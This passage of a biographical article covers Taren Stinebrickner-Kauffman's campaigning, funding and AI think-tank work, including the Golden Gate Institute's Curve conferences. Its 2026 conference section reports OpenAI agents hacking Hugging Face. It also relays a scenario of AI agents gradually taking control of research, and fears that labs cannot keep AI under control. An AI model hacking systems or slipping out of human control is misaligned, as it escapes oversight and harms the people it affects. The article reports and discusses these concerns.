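"Whitewash" is too strong a word for MIT's own report, in which the reviewers faulted the university on the central issue. Her complaint about unequal treatment is better supported, since MIT gave prosecutors some documents before receiving a subpoena and the reviewers found it slow to respond to the defence. It is doubtful that MIT could have stopped the case, since the government went ahead even though JSTOR had settled with Swartz and declined to support a prosecution. But MIT's view would have carried more weight than JSTOR's, because several charges depended on whether Swartz had permission to use MIT's network.

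### What became of Aaron's Law and open access

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, drafted Aaron's Law within days of the first protests. She and Senator Ron Wyden introduced a fuller version that June. It would have stopped the government from treating a breach of a website's terms of service or an employer's rules as a federal crime, according to Next TV's *Sens. Introduce 'Aaron's Law' 'Fix' to CFAA*. Stinebrickner-Kauffman had asked for as sweeping a bill as possible.

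Aaron's Law might not have helped Swartz. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *The Impact of "Aaron's Law" on Aaron Swartz's Case*, Kerr thought the first draft would have made no difference to Swartz's case, and a lawyer at EFF seemed to agree. The sponsors' 2015 version defined access without authorisation as knowingly getting round a technological or physical barrier, which would protect someone who lies about their age on Facebook. A prosecutor could still have argued that the definition covered changing a computer's address after JSTOR had blocked it.

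Kevin Collier reported in the Daily Dot that the 2013 bill never came to a vote. Lofgren and Wyden tried again in April 2015, this time with a Republican senator, Rand Paul. LegiScan's *US HB1918* (2015) records that the House bill died in committee, and so did the Senate's.

The Supreme Court eventually brought about part of the reform. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not broken the Act, because he was allowed to use the database. Under the ruling, people exceed their access only if they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them. Kerr had predicted in 2013 that the courts would probably settle that question within a year or so. He thought the Swartz case called for making it harder to turn a minor offence into a felony, but the ruling did not do that.

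Open access advanced further. In February 2013 the White House told the larger federal research agencies to make the papers they funded free to read, generally within a year of publication. In 2022 it extended this to all agencies and told them to end the delay. Neither policy opened the older literature held by libraries such as JSTOR, so Stinebrickner-Kauffman's demand for all research "for all time" remains unmet. The White House issued the 2013 policy in response to a 2012 petition, so she should not be credited with it.

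### MoveOn and Change.org

After leaving SumOfUs in 2016, she worked in MoveOn's video lab, which made political videos for social media. Her biographies don't give her dates or duties there. In 2017 she became entrepreneur-in-residence at New Media Ventures, the fund that had given SumOfUs its seed money. She helped young organisations grow, including Swing Left, which directs volunteers to closely contested districts, and Mijente, a Latino organising group.

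She then became a senior product manager at Change.org, a job that involves deciding what a software team should build and in what order. Anyone can start a petition on Change.org, as Mark Shields did against Apple, so its software has to work for people with no campaigning experience. The features she worked on are unknown.

Some online biographies put the residency after Change.org. Christie George, the fund's outgoing president, dates it to 2017 in *Announcing NMV's New President, Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman*. Her date is more reliable because the fund had hosted Stinebrickner-Kauffman less than three years earlier. It also fits the notice from the recruiter, Bridge Partners, that Stinebrickner-Kauffman came to the presidency in 2020 straight from Change.org.

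### New Media Ventures

New Media Ventures, founded in 2010, applies the methods of venture capital to progressive politics. It puts fairly small sums into many early-stage media and technology projects that it hopes will have a lasting political effect, expecting a few successes to make up for the failures. It combines its own fund with a network of "angel" investors, individuals who put their own money into start-ups.

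Projects apply through open calls, and the fund then examines the promising ones more closely. Stinebrickner-Kauffman sat on the investment committee for this stage in 2019. The fund can support both charities and businesses because it can make grants as well as investments, which may return money for later projects.

New Media Ventures reported in Tides' *New Media Ventures Education Fund* that it had reviewed thousands of pitches and invested $10 million in 60 start-ups, an average of about $167,000 each. It also claimed to have "catalyzed" more than $50 million in later funding, or more than five dollars for every dollar it invested, but some of those start-ups would have found other backers without it.

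The fund made its best-known investments before she became president. Consumer Reports lists them in her biography as "early investments", including Upworthy, a site that specialised in viral stories; CrowdTangle, which tracked how posts spread on social media; and Vote.org, which helps people register to vote. As entrepreneur-in-residence, she helped Swing Left grow, but her predecessors deserve most of the credit for choosing the early investments. A list of successes also leaves out the start-ups that failed, so it can't show how well the fund chose.

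She became president in March 2020, as the pandemic took hold and eight months before a presidential election. Her job was to raise money, decide how to use it and share what the fund had learned. In George's announcement, she warned that the pandemic could "destabilize our democracy" and derail movements for change, and that funders had a huge responsibility to prevent this. Under her, the fund prioritized voting rights and local media.

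Few investments can be confidently dated to her time at New Media Ventures. TeaserClub's *New Media Ventures*, a database of investments, lists a 2020 grant to Indiegraf, a Vancouver company that supports independent news outlets. The grant fits her interest in local media, but the fund may have made it before she arrived. The database also lists a 2022 investment in co:census, which makes data analysis software, but she left that year and may have had no part in it.

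She came to the post by an unusual route, having taken the fund's money as a founder, advised other recipients and helped to choose new ones. She therefore knew what an organisation needs before it has any donors. But a fund led by people from its own network may favour founders it already knows, a problem that open calls partly remedy.

In 2020, Stinebrickner-Kauffman also joined the board of Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers. Like SumOfUs, it is concerned with how companies behave, but its influence depends on public trust in its tests. Her role as a board member was to oversee the organisation, not to run its campaigns.

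She stepped down as president of New Media Ventures in 2022. According to a speaker biography from Hollyhock, a Canadian retreat centre, she stayed on as a senior adviser and set up a consulting practice in digital and political innovation.

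## Work on AI at AI Impact Lab and the Golden Gate Institute, to 2026

Stinebrickner-Kauffman became interested in AI while trying to write a novel. According to AI Impact Lab, the consultancy she later founded, she experimented with ChatGPT and similar tools to get past writer's block. She decided that these tools could transform the work of charities and campaigning groups, but that small, overstretched teams would struggle to keep up with them.

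### AI Impact Lab

The consultancy probably began in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the lab's website uses the name Ekō, which SumOfUs adopted in 2023. The site's reference to her "nearly 20 years of experience" also fits 2023 if counted from her first known campaign job, in 2004.

The lab sold its services to nonprofits and to companies with a social mission. It studied how AI might affect a client's field, assessed where AI could save the client time, recommended tools and trained staff to use them. The lab also used its website to demonstrate AI tools. An image generator made the illustrations, another program made Stinebrickner-Kauffman's portrait, and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, co-wrote the text. In captions, the lab pointed this out and invited readers to learn how to do the same at work.

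Ben Wikler, then chair of the Wisconsin Democratic Party and once a campaigner at Avaaz, endorsed her on the home page of AI Impact Lab. He wrote that the lab had "the potential to revolutionize" how such organisations worked. It is not known who the lab's clients were or how much they gained.

### Founding the Golden Gate Institute

In the spring of 2025 she took on a broader job, helping people in power make sense of AI at a new think tank. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, introduced it in *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, a post in his newsletter, Second Thoughts. He began with two forecasts. AI 2027, a scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and others, predicted that superintelligence could arrive in as little as three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had just interviewed two researchers from the research group Epoch AI, under the title "AGI is Still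 30 Years Away". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, while superintelligence would far surpass them. The forecasts therefore differed by more than their dates, because the earlier date was for the greater achievement.

Newman had worked in technology for 40 years and followed AI for much of every day, but he could not reconcile the two forecasts. He thought AI was moving too fast for experts to reach a consensus and that they were talking past one another, leaving politicians, company leaders and civil society with nobody to guide them. He believed this confusion was already causing needless fights and bad decisions, such as the failure to adopt basic transparency measures.

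Newman's remedy was to hold meetings and publish accessible analysis. For each meeting, the institute would choose a topic, pick people who knew about it and prepare well enough to steer the discussion. It would then use what they said, along with published work, to explain the subject to a broad audience. He renamed his newsletter from "Am I Stronger Yet?" to "Second Thoughts" because it would compare the many reactions to a development instead of trying to be first with the news.

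The Golden Gate Institute for AI works on four questions:

- how quickly AI's abilities will advance
- how quickly people will adopt it, and what that will do to the economy
- how democratic and other key institutions must adapt
- how to bring about its beneficial uses

Whether meetings can help depends on why the experts disagree. If they use words differently or have not read each other's work, a conversation may resolve the disagreement. If they disagree about something nobody can yet check, a conversation can at most show them where their views differ. It may not even do that if their salaries depend on one answer.

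A session at the institute's 2025 conference paired the lead author of *AI 2027* with Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, who expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Pariser reported in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that they agreed on a good deal, including that the coding tasks AI could handle alone might quadruple in size within a year and that progress in the laboratory was far ahead of use in the real world. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems research and build their own successors. Kapoor's side thought it was a long way off, if it ever came. Readers who know this can ignore much of the argument about timelines and watch for signs of recursive self-improvement.

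The three people behind the institute had different skills. Newman had co-founded Writely, the start-up that became Google Docs, and already had a readership. Rachel Weinberg had founded and run The Curve, an AI conference first held in November 2024. Newman introduced Stinebrickner-Kauffman as someone who had spent her career combining technology and social impact, and mentioned her time running a fund and her consultancy. She had also built SumOfUs from nothing, useful experience for a new nonprofit.

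Newman called Weinberg his co-founder and said that Stinebrickner-Kauffman was joining them. But the Golden Gate Institute for AI names all three as its founding team, as does *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025), an entry in the outside directory Civic Tech Field Guide. Stinebrickner-Kauffman was there when the institute was announced, so it is fair to call her a founder. She is chief executive, Newman is chairman and president, and he lists Weinberg as director of events.

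### How The Curve works

The Curve brings together people who would not normally meet for a weekend at Lighthaven, a cluster of converted houses in Berkeley. People apply or are recommended, and the organisers choose among them for a mix of views, expertise and influence. The first edition had 220 guests. The institute ran the second with the charitable funding platform Manifund. The organisers planned for 250 guests, according to Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025), but about 350 came.

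The organisers encourage guests to skip sessions and talk to each other, and give them a roster to help them choose whom to look for. Many sessions are debates or workshops in rooms the size of a living room, and after most talks the speaker stays to answer questions. Some sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This lets someone from an AI company depart from the company's official position. It also makes remarks harder for outsiders to judge, because they can't tell whether a remark came from a chief scientist or a lobbyist.

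The speakers announced for the Golden Gate Institute for AI's 2026 event, *The Curve*, came from opposed camps. They included the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has fought regulation, and leaders of groups that campaign for more of it. They also included the president of the Service Employees International Union and the director of a technology institute at the AFL-CIO, where Stinebrickner-Kauffman once worked. About one in seven of the announced speakers worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or OpenAI's foundation.

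But the organisers look for guests who expect AI to be "a transformative technology", which narrows the range of views on the question Newman started from. *Bending the Curve* (Mowshowitz, 2025) described a board where guests at the second edition used pins to rate AI's importance. Level 8 stood for inventions such as electricity and the internet, level 9 for agriculture or fire, and level 10 for the rise of the human species. Most chose 10. The person who set up the board later explained that he had placed the only pin at 8 himself, as an example, because he wrongly expected some guests to go lower.

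Some sceptics do attend. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Kapoor and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising AI companies' claims, among earlier guests. The pins came only from people who chose to take part, so they may not represent everyone. Still, a politician at The Curve would meet few people who think AI is overrated.

Inviting opponents also doesn't guarantee that they will argue. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert spent his weekend debating timelines. In *Thoughts on The Curve*, he reported that the sequence of events in AI 2027, in which AI automates first research engineers and later research itself, was becoming a standard starting point for such debates. Mowshowitz, however, kept meeting people who discussed jobs, privacy or democracy as if AI would barely improve further, and who never said why. Both accounts are probably accurate, since guests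 choose their own sessions, but that choice also means two camps can share a venue for three days and hardly test each other's assumptions.

### Who pays

An individual ticket for the 2026 conference cost $450 if bought early, $600 at the regular price and $1,200 late. Institutions paid more, and "supporters" paid up to $6,000. The price included seven meals, and the organisers offered discounts and occasionally travel support to people who could not afford it.

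The Golden Gate Institute for AI also offered sponsorship packages at $8,000, $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000, apparently for the 2025 edition. The three more expensive tiers each included a session, and the $80,000 tier came with a prime-time slot on the main stage. Selling all eight available packages at full price would have raised $280,000, as much as 467 individual tickets at the regular 2026 price.

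Selling sessions is common at conferences, but it matters more at one that promotes its programme as carefully balanced. Companies can buy slots that critics without a budget would have to persuade the organisers to give them. It is not known how many packages the institute sold, who bought them or how much say it kept over the sessions. Eight sessions would have been a small part of a crowded schedule.

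The institute also receives grants, including $450,000 in core support from the Packard Foundation. A charity can spend core support on salaries and rent, whereas a project grant must be spent on a particular piece of work. For a think tank that wants to seem fair to both AI companies and their critics, such support is better than a company's sponsorship. It is unclear how much of the institute's income the grant represents.

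### The October 2026 conference

The third edition, on 2–4 October 2026, was much gloomier. That summer OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one laboratory leader said this had substantially increased his fear of losing control. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, found the guests warm on the surface, with dread "bordering on panic" underneath. Newman said in his opening remarks that no one person could make sense of developments any more.

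In 2025, Pariser had the impression that guests thought recursive self-improvement was perhaps only a few years away, and perhaps much longer. A year later, most of the people he spoke to thought it would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed. One panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code at a leading company in early 2027, run most of the experiments by the middle of the year and set the research agenda by the end. Nobody in the scenario ever decides to hand over control. A friend of Pariser's at one of the big laboratories told him that they all had a plan for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan after that.

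Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was slightly more cautious, but said that "long timelines aren't what they used to be." She described a "minimum viable superintelligence" that could work alone for long periods, keep learning and copy itself, even if it never learned some human skills, such as braiding a child's hair. She guessed that it might be 5 to 10 years away and thought it would need no extraordinary breakthrough.

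Several speakers wanted to limit how intelligent AI systems may become, though they gave few details. The technology journalist Casey Newton found this the most striking idea he heard all weekend. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) suggested that governments could, for example, restrict the use of the most advanced models for AI research, cap a system's computing power or number of copies, or forbid companies to deploy models above a certain level of ability. The main objection, he wrote, is that no single company or country could enforce such a limit, and the American government opposed the idea.

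Newton could not name the speakers because they spoke under the Chatham House Rule. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's role in the 2026 conference is unknown.

### Evidence of its effect

Nearly everyone who has written about The Curve liked it. The institute's favourite endorsement is from the journalist Kevin Roose, who said it "felt like an event where history was happening". After the 2025 edition, the organisers asked some guests for their thoughts and published eight responses in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. The organisers chose these eight people from 350 guests, so their responses aren't enough to tell what the typical guest thought.

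Some of the eight described something specific. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said she had heard dozens of concrete ideas about student privacy and AI safety, and hoped to use them to train union members. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, learned that safety researchers in the Bay Area and the hard right shared a fear that AI might badly damage society, and thought they could form a coalition. These accounts are better evidence than general praise, but they describe what people hoped to do. It is not known whether the union changed its training.

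Independent accounts are also favourable. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found the other guests outstanding and everyone cooperative. Joshua Achiam, who then worked at OpenAI and gave a talk, called the event "exceptionally thought-provoking" in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*, though speakers have reason to be polite about their hosts. Pariser's two long reports are more critical, but the institute published both, and he comes from Stinebrickner-Kauffman's professional world, having run MoveOn and helped found Avaaz and Upworthy.

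Pariser mostly criticized the companies. In 2025 he found their staff's predictions about society interesting but "ungrounded in any general sense of social dynamics, politics, or history". He was struck by the argument, heard from Clark, that Anthropic needs to build dangerous technology to warn people about it. Pariser compared this to founding Shell to expose the harm oil does. To its credit, the institute let him publish these doubts in its own newsletter.

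Accounts differ on what the guests needed to learn. Sam Hammond, an economist at a conservative think tank, said that The Curve helps people from Washington see what technologists in San Francisco see. But an attendee who helped run the 2025 event wrote in *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025) that the policy people were much better informed than he had expected. He thought their proposals lagged behind the technology for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. He guessed that the conference's most important effect was the new contacts between people from rival camps. If he was right, explaining AI to officials will change less than Newman's diagnosis implies.

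Very little of this reaches people who weren't there. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, wrote after the 2025 edition that the distance between The Curve and the rest of the world "remains vast". The institute has tried to narrow it by posting videos of some talks and publishing accounts like Pariser's. Newton did more in one respect, by reporting in a column within days that people close to the industry were discussing a cap on intelligence.

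No one has shown that the conference changed a law or a company's decision. Any such effect would be hard to show, because a useful conversation at Lighthaven would be one influence among many and probably confidential. When she was at SumOfUs, Stinebrickner-Kauffman would have called attendance at a popular conference a vanity metric. The institute could at least ask guests for their forecasts before and after the conference, or check a year later which of them had worked together.

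### Her own views on AI

Few statements about AI in Stinebrickner-Kauffman's own words can be found. The text on AI Impact Lab's website is enthusiastic in tone, but Claude co-wrote it, so it is a poor guide to how she would put things herself. Her profile on Second Thoughts consists of a job title, a mention of the lab and the phrase "Helping society navigate the AI transition".

Newman thanked her and Weinberg for helping him write the announcement of the institute, and told readers that both would write for the newsletter, though it is unclear whether she has. She presumably agrees with the announcement's broad argument, since she helped write it, but it is in Newman's voice and describes his frustration, so his particular opinions are not evidence of hers.

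Her best-documented public appearance on AI is an interview she conducted at The Curve in 2025 with Joe Allen, a writer for War Room, the programme hosted by Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Allen opposes most AI, along with surveillance and the wish to merge people with machines, from what Pariser called a somewhat apocalyptic Christian point of view. Pariser said the session was the most packed of the conference, and he thought the audience responded well to Allen because he spoke in moral and spiritual terms, which few others there did.

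The pairing with Allen was unusual because Stinebrickner-Kauffman had spent most of her career working for progressive causes. It is a good example of the institute's purpose, and the size of the audience suggests that guests wanted to hear from someone outside their usual circles. It does not show what she thinks of Allen's views. Allen was among the speakers announced for 2026.

The institute is also careful about taking sides. When it published one guest essay, it said it was not endorsing specific policy proposals. This caution makes sense for an organisation that needs both Andreessen Horowitz and the unions to accept its invitations, and may be one reason its chief executive has said so little in public about what governments should do. However, the institute's mission statement begins with the claim that AI "will transform the world at an unprecedented pace", although how fast AI will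 advance is the first question it was set up to examine.
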